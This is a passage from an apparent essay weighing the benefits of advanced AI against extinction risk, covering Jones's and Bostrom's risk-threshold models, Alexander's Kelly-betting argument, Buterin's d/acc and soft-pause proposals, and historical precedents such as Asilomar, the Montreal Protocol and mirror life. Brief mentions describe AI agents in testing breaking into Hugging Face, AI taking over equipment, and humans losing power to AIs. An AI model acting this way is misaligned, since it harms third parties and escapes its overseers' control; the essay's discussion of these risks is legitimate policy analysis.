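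The worry about an error that can't be undone also applies to nuclear arsenals, engineered pathogens and mirror life, which is hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. Most optimists can comfortably accept this, because they can oppose making a deadlier flu virus and still want gene therapy for sickle-cell disease. The worry about concentrated power applies to many more technologies. It applies strongly to nuclear weapons, and to some degree to almost any technology that only governments or large companies can afford.

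Narayanan and Kapoor think civilian AI is like cars and nuclear power, which have turned out well. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. A reactor accident mostly harms the country that has the reactor, so that country has a strong reason to be careful. They expect AI accidents to be similarly local, and they leave military AI out of their argument. The Hugging Face incident does not fit this comparison well, because OpenAI ran the test and another company suffered the break-in.

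A feature can be unique to AI without being a reason to oppose it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, improved far beyond any human player without harming anyone. Self-improvement becomes frightening when the system also has aims its developers haven't noticed, because each new generation leaves them less time to find the fault and is better able to hide it. Combining the differences therefore strengthens the case for an exception, but also requires more claims to be true.

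## How much risk of catastrophe would outweigh the benefits?

Aaronson might accept a 2 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, while Julian Hazell finds 10 per cent far too high. People often name limits like these without explaining how they chose them. A reasoned limit depends on how much there is to gain, how much there is to lose, and whose interests count.

### The threshold formula

Suppose that advanced AI can have only two results. Either it succeeds and makes the world better by an amount *G*, or it kills everyone, which is worse than the status quo by an amount *L*. If the probability of extinction is *p*, building it is worthwhile on average only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, which means that

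$$p<\frac{G}{G+L}$$

If catastrophe would be as bad as success would be good, the risk outweighs the benefits once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 50 per cent. If catastrophe would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent. Königs calls a technology with a 20 per cent chance of ending humanity unfavourable, so he is assuming that extinction would be more than four times as bad as success would be good.

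The eight billion people now alive have about 40 years left on average, or 320 billion years in total. If successful AI would double this and only these people count, the possible gain and the possible loss are both 320 billion years, so people should accept any risk of catastrophe below 50 per cent.

If we also count future generations, and assume that without a catastrophe ten billion people would be alive at any time for the next million years, extinction would mean losing about ten quadrillion years of life. If later generations would get advanced AI anyway, building it soon doesn't benefit them, so the gain is still only 320 billion years. The threshold falls to about 0.003 per cent, or 1 in 31,000.

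But suppose later generations will never have advanced AI unless we build it now, and that it would make every year of their lives twice as good. The gain from advanced AI is then about as large as the loss from a catastrophe, and the threshold is 50 per cent again. Concern for future generations is therefore a much better reason to postpone advanced AI than to give it up forever.

The formula also assumes that only the average result matters. Most people would not bet their house on a coin toss, even if they stood to win slightly more than a second house. Scott Alexander thinks civilisation should be similarly cautious.

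### Alexander's argument from Kelly betting

In a 2023 essay, Alexander imagines a casino where you start with $1,000 and can bet once a day on a coin toss at even money. You are slightly psychic, so you guess right 75 per cent of the time. Every dollar you stake becomes $1.50 on average, so it seems you should stake as much as you can.

The Kelly criterion is a rule for what share of your wealth to stake on repeated favourable bets so that it grows fastest in the long run. If you stake a share *f* each time, a win multiplies your money by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many bets you will win about three quarters of the time, so your long-run growth per bet depends on

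$$0.75\ln(1+f)+0.25\ln(1-f)$$

This is largest when *f* is one half. The table shows what happens to $1,000 over four bets.

| Share staked each time | Average result | Result after three wins and one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,216 | $1,198 |
| 25% | $1,602 | $1,465 |
| 50% | $2,441 | $1,688 |
| 75% | $3,574 | $1,340 |
| 100% | $5,063 | $0 |

The average keeps rising because a few lucky gamblers who never lose become very rich. But a gambler with ordinary luck does best by staking half, and ends up with nothing if she stakes everything.

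Most of Alexander's figures are about right, though he warns that he is bad at maths. After five bets of everything you have, the average is $7,594, and there is a 76 per cent chance that you have lost it all. After fifty bets, the chance of ruin is 99.99994 per cent, so about one gambler in 1.8 million still has any money. His one real error is saying that a gambler who bets a single dollar each time would have $1,008 on average after five bets, when the correct figure is $1,002.50. The error, which does not affect his argument, seems to come from having her bet her winnings as well.

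Alexander thinks we should bet on science and technology whenever we stand to lose much less than the whole world. Building nuclear reactors at full speed, for example, might have led to one or two more disasters like Chernobyl. But developing a technology that could destroy the world means risking everything.

He compares ten gambles on technologies like nuclear power with ten on technologies like AI, and supposes that each gamble has an even chance of going well. About five of the gambles on technologies like nuclear power go badly, killing a few people in accidents, and everyone else keeps the benefits of the other five. With technologies like AI, a single failure kills everyone, so humanity survives only if all ten gambles go well, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

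### Objections to the Kelly argument

Applied strictly, the Kelly criterion rules out far more than Alexander wants it to. As the share staked approaches 100 per cent, the second term in the formula falls without limit, so no prize can make up for any chance of ruin, however small. If we treated extinction like bankruptcy, we would have to reject a medicine with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone.

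Alexander does not accept this. He says even the first vaccination carried some absurdly small risk of creating a germ that killed everybody, and he thinks people should sometimes take such risks. He also agrees that it would be depressing if nobody ever built AI and humanity died of something else a century or two later. He must therefore think extinction is extremely bad but not infinitely bad. In that case we need to know how bad it is compared with what we might gain, which the Kelly criterion does not measure.

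The criterion also works best over a long series of bets. Someone who follows it for long enough will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes a different share, but this is not a reason to follow it for a single bet. Superintelligence may be a single gamble, in which case the figure of 1 in 1,024 does not apply. That figure also depends on the even chance that Alexander stipulates. If ten technologies each had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving all ten.

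Still, losing a single gamble can prevent us from taking any later ones. If AI killed everyone, humanity would also lose whatever it would have gained from future medicines and sources of energy. Techno-optimists expect those gains to be very large, so they should consider extinction a greater loss than pessimists do.

One of Alexander's readers replied that AI research is a vast number of separate projects, such as a chess program or ChatGPT, rather than a single bet. Someone following the Kelly criterion would try a few and raise the stakes if they went well. This is good advice while each project risks only part of what we have. But if one of the later projects could kill everyone, and nobody can tell in advance which one, the success of earlier projects does not make that one safe.

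Another reader argued that refusing to develop AI is the real bet of 100 per cent, because it makes sense only if we are certain that AI will be as bad as its critics say. That is an exaggeration, since people who wait can change their minds. But refusing does carry risks. Suppose that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself in some other way this century, and that successful AI would reduce this to 5 per cent. People who cared only about humanity's survival should then accept a risk from AI of up to about 5.3 per cent, if their only alternative was never to build it. (At that level, humanity's chance of survival is 90 per cent either way.)

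*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighs the danger from AI against the other dangers AI might remove. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. He was worried to find that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

### Jones on growth and extinction

When governments decide how much to spend on safer roads, they put a price on the lives they expect to save. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) uses such prices to work out how much danger people should accept in return for becoming rich. A peer-reviewed version appeared as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

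In his simplest model, people can run a powerful AI for as many years as they like. Each year, it raises consumption (what people can buy and use) by 10 per cent, about five times the usual American growth rate, but it also has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Eventually people should switch it off and live on what they have gained.

To find the right moment, Jones compares the growth from one more year with the risk. Let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* the yearly chance of extinction, and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. People should continue as long as

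$$\delta v<g$$

A typical American estimate of the value of a life is about $10 million, or $250,000 for each year that a 40-year-old has left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v*, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent, running the AI for another year brings 10 per cent more growth but carries an expected loss equivalent to 6 per cent of a year's consumption, so people should go ahead. If the risk is 2 per cent, the loss is 12 per cent, and they should never switch the AI on. Jones acknowledges that he made up the risk and growth figures.

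As people grow richer, their lives become more valuable to them and an extra dollar matters less, so *v* rises. With the 1 per cent risk, they should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists call *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so wellbeing cannot exceed a fixed limit.

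If *γ* is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times as rich if they survive but carries a one in three chance that they die out first. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of dying out. If *γ* is 3, they should stop in less than two and a half years, having run a 2 per cent risk.

Jones then considers a one-time gamble on an AI that either kills everyone immediately or makes the economy grow much faster from then on. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that people should accept. A singularity here means growth so fast that consumption becomes infinite.

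| *γ* | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, half the death rate | Singularity, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2, infinite wealth is worth little because the value of a life has a ceiling. If we score death as 0 and the life of an average American today as 6, the ceiling is 7. Infinite wealth gains 1 and extinction loses 6, so the threshold formula gives 1/7, or about 14 per cent. But ordinary growth would bring people part of the way to the ceiling anyway, and on Jones's assumptions this halves the threshold to 7.1 per cent. If *γ* is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, and people should accept any risk short of certain death in return for infinite wealth. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, as will most readers.

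Longer lives raise the threshold much more than wealth does, because in the model each extra dollar is worth less than the last, while extra years of life keep their value. If AI only halved the death rate, the threshold would already be 25 per cent. The case for taking large risks therefore depends mainly on medicine. An optimist who hopes AI will cure ageing has much more reason to accept those risks than one who hopes for cheaper goods and faster software.

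How much risk a person should accept also depends on how much they consume. If *γ* is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only two and a half years' consumption. She should accept the 2 per cent yearly risk that the average American should refuse. If everyone has to take the same gamble, rich and poor people may reasonably disagree about it.

When Jones gives the future more weight, the threshold falls towards zero if AI brings a singularity but doesn't lengthen lives, because people are risking a long future for a limited gain. If AI also halves the death rate, the threshold rises above 90 per cent. The birth rate stays the same in this version, so the population grows faster forever, and the extra people count as a benefit. If the number of births each year is fixed instead, doubling everyone's lifespan gives a threshold of 50 per cent.

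Both results assume that if people refuse AI, their death rate will stay the same forever. If ordinary medicine, or a safer AI built later, would eventually halve the death rate anyway, distant generations gain nothing from taking the risk early, and the threshold falls sharply. The 90 per cent figure is therefore relevant to a permanent ban but not to a delay.

Jones also acknowledges that his model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's own chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is much worse, since nobody would be left to have children or to remember the dead. If they are right, his thresholds are too high.

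He also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer. A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), estimates what that would be worth. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year. Jones notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its income to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. These figures show how much people should be willing to pay if the spending works, but not whether it will work.

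Pausing AI development would also allow more time for safety work. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to calculate how long a pause should last. The following year, Houlden found a mistake in his code. The original program had stopped at answers that were better than nearby ones but not necessarily the best overall. After he corrected it, pauses were worthwhile in some cases where the original results had included none.

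### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Critics sometimes accuse AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers to compare humanity to a patient who will die without dangerous surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless something changes.

Bostrom considers only people who are alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived. At that rate they would live for about 1,400 more years. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching it raises their life expectancy if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If AI medicine added only 20 years, the threshold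 would be 33 per cent.

These figures are high partly because a life of 1,400 years is counted as 35 times as valuable as a life of 40. Bostrom also tries discounting future years of life by 3 per cent a year. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, and the threshold falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. Most of the benefit lies centuries away, so anyone who cares mainly about the next few decades has little reason to risk those decades for it.

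He also allows for people who value each extra year less than the one before, using a figure from health economics. Such people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, as he thinks nearly everyone would. But those who didn't discount the future would accept the gamble if the chance of death fell to 40 per cent. Many people would surely refuse that too, so the adjustment may be too small.

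People can also wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year as researchers learn more about safety. If it falls by a tenth of its value each year and there is no discounting, the best wait is about eight months when the risk starts at 20 per cent, and more than nine years when it starts at 50 per cent. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, these waits become 2.6 years and 11.3 years. If the risk starts at only 5 per cent, it is best to go ahead at once at either discount rate.

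The longest delays are worthwhile when safety research makes fairly slow progress. If progress is very fast, people don't need to wait long, and if there is none, they gain nothing by waiting.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a superintelligence but before they release it widely, since researchers could then study the real system. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and then pausing for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan assumes that developers can study the system safely before release, which is a substantial assumption because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

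He does not present his results as a policy. He says that a badly run pause could push research into secret military projects or less careful countries, or could turn into an unintended permanent ban. He also points out that old, sick and poor people have more reason to hurry than comfortable young people. A woman of 85 will probably not live to benefit from a twenty-year delay, although she may want one for her grandchildren's sake.

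The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, strongly objects to Bostrom's paper, partly because it leaves out future generations. He recalls Bostrom's claim in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Someone who believes that cannot accept a 20 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for longer lives for people alive today. Bostrom openly leaves the interests of future people for later work. But Haggstrom thinks he should take responsibility for what he chose to publish first, since politicians might read the paper as advice.

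Haggstrom also doubts that most people want what is good for them according to the model. He thinks that if ordinary people were offered a chance to live to 1,000 in return for even a 1 per cent risk that AI would kill everyone in 2030, they would think the offer was insane. He says developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. Even if the arithmetic is correct, this is a good objection to imposing the gamble on others, since people can already refuse surgery that their doctor thinks would lengthen their lives.

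### How much risk must a year's delay remove?

We can use the same assumptions to work out when a delay of one year is worth its cost. Let *p* be the risk of extinction if superintelligence arrives now and *q* the risk if it arrives a year later. Let *d* be the share of living people who die during the year of waiting. If we count only people now alive and don't discount the future, waiting is better when

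$$1+1400(1-d)(1-q)>1400(1-p)$$

The 1 on the left is roughly the year that people live while they wait.

The value of *d* matters a great deal. Bostrom gets an average of 40 remaining years by assuming that 2.5 per cent of people die every year, which would be about 200 million deaths in the first year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the population. Most people are young or middle-aged, so most of their deaths are decades away. His model therefore overstates the deaths from a short delay by a factor of more than three.

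The table shows how many percentage points of risk a year's delay must remove to be worthwhile. The last column includes future generations. It assumes that other dangers have a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation in a century, or about 0.1 per cent a year, and that a successful superintelligence would remove them. It leaves out the year of benefits that a delay would lose, because Ord's work on advancing progress suggests that one year is very little compared with a long future.

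| Risk if AI arrives now | Living people, Bostrom's death rate | Living people, actual death rate | Future generations included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

A higher starting risk lowers the requirement, because people who will probably die when AI arrives lose less by waiting for it.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, or two percentage points. That reduction only just justifies a year's delay at Bostrom's death rate, but is nearly four times what would justify it at the actual rate. Putting the actual rate into his formula for the best launch date lengthens the recommended wait from eight months to about eleven years. The right answer is somewhat shorter, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

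If a year of research would remove only a hundredth of the risk, or 0.2 percentage points, the delay would be worthwhile for the sake of future generations but not for people alive today. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk. Amodei is hopeful about what an extra year or two could do, but a pause that also stopped safety research might not reduce the risk at all.

Anyone who thinks the risk is very small has a good reason to oppose even a short delay. If the starting risk is 2 per cent, a one-year delay would have to remove about a third of it to be worthwhile for people now alive. If the starting risk is below about 0.7 per cent, the delay would not be worthwhile for them even if it made superintelligence perfectly safe.

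## Can one technology be held back while the rest advances?

A year's delay can be very valuable if it lowers the risk from superintelligence, but many people doubt that anyone can bring one about. They argue that somebody will eventually invent whatever is possible, that a country that stops will just fall behind, or that useful AI and dangerous AI are the same technology.

### Changing the order of inventions

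Nick Bostrom named the selective approach "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from other technologies. In biology, that meant developing vaccines, sensors and protective clothing faster while delaying biological weapons as long as possible. In *Superintelligence*, he conjectured that people will eventually gain every important capability technology allows unless research effectively stops. His proposal can therefore work if protection arrives before the danger, even if the dangerous technology is eventually invented, as when a population is already immune to a new virus.

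The best order isn't always obvious. Suppose advanced nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction and superintelligence a 20 per cent chance. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can probably make nanotechnology safe, so the chance is 80 per cent. Bostrom made this argument, without the numbers, for facing superintelligence first. But he also thought a later superintelligence would be safer, because people would have had longer to learn how to control it. The extra time would have to cut the risk from 20 per cent to below about 11 per cent for waiting to be safer overall. Someone can therefore accept Bostrom's principle and still want AI soon.

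*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a principle for governments, companies and research funders. It contrasts technologies that increase risk with safety, defensive and substitute technologies, which reduce it. For a coal plant, a chimney filter is a safety technology because it makes the plant itself cleaner. An air purifier in a nearby house is defensive, and a solar farm is a substitute because it makes the plant unnecessary.

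Sandbrink and colleagues cite climate policy as a precedent, because governments have deliberately favoured low-emission technologies. They find that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and that doing so can help even after a harmful technology has spread. Solar power was still worth having, for example, even though it became cheap more than a century after the first coal-fired power stations opened. In a note announcing their paper, they also saw merit in a broader definition of technology that includes methods and the design of institutions, so that a better way to inspect laboratories would count as a protective technology too.

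Protective technologies are harder to tell from dangerous ones than these examples suggest. A missile shield is defensive, but a country that has one may feel safer attacking first. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that an advance that helps attack and defence equally is neutral, unless a responsible country makes it, in which case it is welcome. This test works only for people who agree on which countries are responsible. A stricter test is to imagine that everybody has the technology, including the people we trust least. We would be safer if everybody had air filters, but not if everybody had a cheap machine for making viruses.

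### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin comes close to adopting the stricter test. In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), he argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to the right direction. He called his programme d/acc, and in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) he spelled the name out as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Its three parts are speed, decentralisation, and a preference for defence over attack.

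He thinks ease of defence and political freedom go together. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to conquer, which helped its small communities govern themselves. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of war that ends with the strongest side ruling everyone.

Buterin explains the programme by describing what goes wrong when people drop one of its parts:

- **No preference for defence.** People spread powerful technology widely and hope for the best. This may prevent one group's dictatorship, but if attack is easy, there is a constant danger of catastrophe. Somebody may also offer to protect everyone and then keep power permanently. And humans as a whole could still lose power to AIs.
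- **No decentralisation.** A central authority keeps everyone safe, in the extreme case with Bostrom's wearable cameras and microphones. Buterin replies that the centre is often itself the source of the danger. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air.
- **No acceleration.** People try to slow technology or economic growth in general. They lose enormous benefits, and unless they live under a totalitarian government, whoever finds a plausible way to cheat gets ahead. Buterin grants that restraint sometimes works, and mentions the success so far in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think it can work forever.

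To show what success might look like, he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the new virus from a single breath, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60 per cent of people follow their device's instructions to wear a mask or stay home, and the disease disappears within two months.

The arithmetic is plausible. An outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Let *R*₀ be that average when nobody takes precautions, *f* the share of infections that air filters prevent, *c* the share of people who take precautions, and *e* how far those people reduce their own spread. Then the average becomes

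$$R=R_0(1-f)(1-ce)$$

If *R*₀ is 3, filters stop half of infections, and 60 per cent of people take precautions that cut their spread by 60 per cent, *R* falls to 0.96 and the outbreak dies out. With filters alone *R* would be 1.5, and with precautions alone 1.92, so the disease would keep spreading. Several weak defences can therefore stop an outbreak together without anyone coordinating them, but the same defences would fail against a virus twice as contagious.

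Buterin wants AI developers to build tools rather than highly autonomous agents. Later, brain–computer interfaces and similar devices would connect people and machines more closely, until superintelligence combined the two. He compares this to building "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots that people pilot in Japanese comics. The pilot stays in control, so the robot won't cause a catastrophe unless a person wants one.

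Competition works against this plan, because a tool that waits for its user is slower than an agent that doesn't, which gives companies a reason to prefer agents. Buterin's own industry is moving toward agents. Coinspeaker (2026) describes his hope that Ethereum will become an economic layer for AI agents. It also describes a new Ethereum standard that lets agents find one another, pay for jobs and check the work, which already puts them some distance from tools operated by a person.

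### If there is too little time

AI safety researchers raised the objection to his 2023 essay that Buterin finds most compelling. They said people could build all the defences he proposed if they had half a century to prepare. But if AI matches humans in three years and far exceeds them three years later, people also have to slow the dangerous technology, which requires strict rules that may upset powerful people. Buterin admitted that he had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence, so he asked himself which rules he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence were perhaps five years away.

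Buterin is wary of rules that fit only current technology. SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training an excellent model for about $6 million, though that figure leaves out earlier research and failed attempts, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Buterin also thinks a military is the most likely source of a catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their armed forces from safety rules.

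His milder proposal is to hold people liable for harm they cause with AI. He would start with users, because they decide what the AI does and, if liable, would prefer systems they can control. Since many users couldn't pay for a disaster, he would also accept liability for companies that build AI or offer it as a service. His most unusual suggestion is to extend liability to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over and uses to do catastrophic harm. Hospitals, laboratories and power companies would then have a strong reason to secure their computers, although it seems harsh to sue a hospital for being the victim of a break-in.

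Liability is weakest against the largest disasters, because nobody can pay more than they have. If an accident would do damage *H*, has probability *p*, and the company that causes it has wealth *W*, the company expects to pay

$$p\times\min(H,W)$$

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company expects to pay only $10 billion, because it can't pay more than it is worth. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $10 billion on prevention. Nor would it expect to pay for an accident that killed everyone, since nobody would be left to sue.

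If Buterin were convinced that liability was not enough, he would choose a "soft pause". Governments would prepare in advance to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware, but not ordinary laptops, would contain a trusted chip that let it run only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would apply to all machines at once, so no government could quietly exempt its own army.

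Epoch AI has found that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows at least fourfold a year. At that rate, cutting developers' computing power by 90 per cent would return them to the level they had about 20 months earlier, and cutting it by 99 per cent would return them to the level of about 40 months earlier. They would keep whatever they had learned about using it efficiently. Safety researchers need computing power too, so unless they received a larger share of what was left, they would also lose some of the time the pause was supposed to give them.

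Buterin calls both proposals stopgaps and wants people to use the time they provide to build defences. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. He gives no calculation for this, and five years seems short for training a very large model, as opposed to running one. But his general point that smaller computers catch up still holds.

In 2026 Vitalik Buterin still preferred having the means to stop AI development to stopping it at once. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2026) reports that he opposed Senator Sanders's proposed halt to AI data centres because it could harm small, decentralised ones, and that he again recommended the ability to cut computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. In April Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), in which Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, the physicist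 behind the name Beff Jezos, debated whether people can or should steer AI at all.

### Technologies that people have held back

Nielsen thinks people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones, and gives as examples DDT and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Governments restricted these only after years of use had revealed the harm. Opponents of superintelligence want people to act before harm occurs, so cases in which scientists or governments did that are more relevant.

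**Recombinant DNA.** In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some of them feared creating a new disease or a bacterium that caused cancer. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and scientists generally complied. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments that might be more dangerous. The American government made its version of the rules a condition of research grants in 1976, then relaxed it over the following years as experiments proved safer than feared.

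The moratorium lasted about seven months, but the rules set some scientists back further. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, where contamination ruined the experiment. The rules were narrow enough that Genentech and its partners could avoid them by building the gene from chemicals, and they made human insulin first.

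In 1963, President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promised not to build bombs in return for help with nuclear power, and inspectors check that they do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian reactors. The treaty was meant to separate two uses of one technology. The separation is imperfect, since India tested a device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

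Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons with sanctions, alliances and sometimes military force. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons programmes that no longer existed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came after the bomb was invented, and the countries that already had bombs kept them. The nuclear case is good evidence that people can slow a weapon's spread for half a century, but very little evidence that they can stop great powers from building one they badly want.

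In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The protocol restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, and a fund helps poorer countries pay for alternatives. Wealthy countries had stopped nearly all production by 1996, and the rest by 2010. Scientists later detected new emissions of a banned CFC in air samples and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities acted. The ban was much cheaper for chemical companies because they could sell substitutes, though some of those substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases.

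Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Dozens of countries have since outlawed the birth of cloned humans, but the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States has no federal ban. Even so, nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby in nearly thirty years, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so a doctor who tried to clone a human would risk many miscarriages and sick children, and few parents want a clone anyway. Society therefore gave up little by holding back human cloning, and scientists continued to work with stem cells and cloned animals.

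### Mirror life

Mirror life is the closest precedent for what opponents of superintelligence want, because nobody could yet make it when scientists asked everyone not to. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse.

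For some biologists this was an attractive goal. It would show how well they understood life, and mirror cells might cheaply produce mirror-image drugs, which last longer in the body because our enzymes cannot easily break them down. But what makes the drugs useful could make the bacteria deadly. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, explained the danger in the journal *Science* and in a technical report of about 300 pages. They reasoned roughly like this:

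1. To mount a full defence, the immune system has to cut up a germ's proteins and show the pieces to its own cells. Human enzymes cut mirror proteins poorly or not at all, so a mirror infection might go largely unopposed.
2. The immune systems of other animals and of plants also depend on recognising molecules of the usual form, so many species could be vulnerable.
3. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and the microbes that eat bacteria would have trouble digesting them.
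4. Mirror bacteria could live on nutrients that have no left or right form, and scientists might engineer them to use ordinary sugars.
5. They could therefore spread through soil, water and living things, with little to stop them.

Nobody has tested the whole argument, and testing it with the real organism would be unsafe. Mirror bacteria might grow too slowly to matter because much of the food around them would have the wrong form. Some parts of the immune system might work better than the scientists fear. Doctors might find antibiotics that work against the bacteria, but they could not treat every forest and farm. If the argument is right, the first escape might be impossible to reverse.

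The scientists concluded that nobody should make mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed that they would be safe, and that funders should refuse to pay for the work. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. The group did not ask chemists to stop making mirror molecules, which are useful and cannot reproduce. Patients can have drugs made from these molecules without anyone making the bacteria, so people would lose little by giving up the dangerous part of the technology.

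In 2025 scientists discussed the details at meetings in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. Researchers agree much more about mirror cells than about the steps leading to them. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Cells use ribosomes to make proteins, and a mirror version would help chemists produce long mirror proteins, but it would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to making a mirror cell. In 2022 Ting Zhu's laboratory in Hangzhou used a mirror enzyme to make the RNA parts of such a ribosome. A rule against mirror ribosomes would give people more warning than a rule against mirror cells, but it would also block more of the useful research.

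It is too early to count mirror life as a case of successful restraint. The scientists thought that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody has yet had the chance to break the rule. Restraint depends mainly on promises from scientists and funders, which a state that wanted a weapon could ignore. Still, several of the scientists best placed to make mirror life decided that they shouldn't, which counts against the claim that scientists will always build whatever would be most interesting.

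### Is invention inevitable?

People often make the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. Stopping one inventor may therefore make little difference once the necessary knowledge is available. Several developers are already working on advanced AI, and they publish many of their methods.

Even if an invention is certain to come eventually, its date may not be fixed. Bostrom accepts that technologies are close to inevitable but still thinks people can change the order in which they arrive. It is also much easier to stop people from doing something expensive, and today's leading AI models require billions of dollars and huge numbers of specialised chips, whereas calculus needed only paper and a clever person. Human cloning shows that a technology can stay unused for decades if few people want it and most governments forbid it.

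The belief that superintelligence is inevitable can also help bring it about, because companies have less reason to hold back if they think someone else will build it anyway. Nielsen remarks that people who justify their work by asking what would happen if China did it first have already given up much of their agency to something larger than any human. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexander Wang, the head of AI at Meta, asked his industry to reconsider whether superintelligence is inevitable, although he also wrote that it "is arriving".

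### Will rivals stop?

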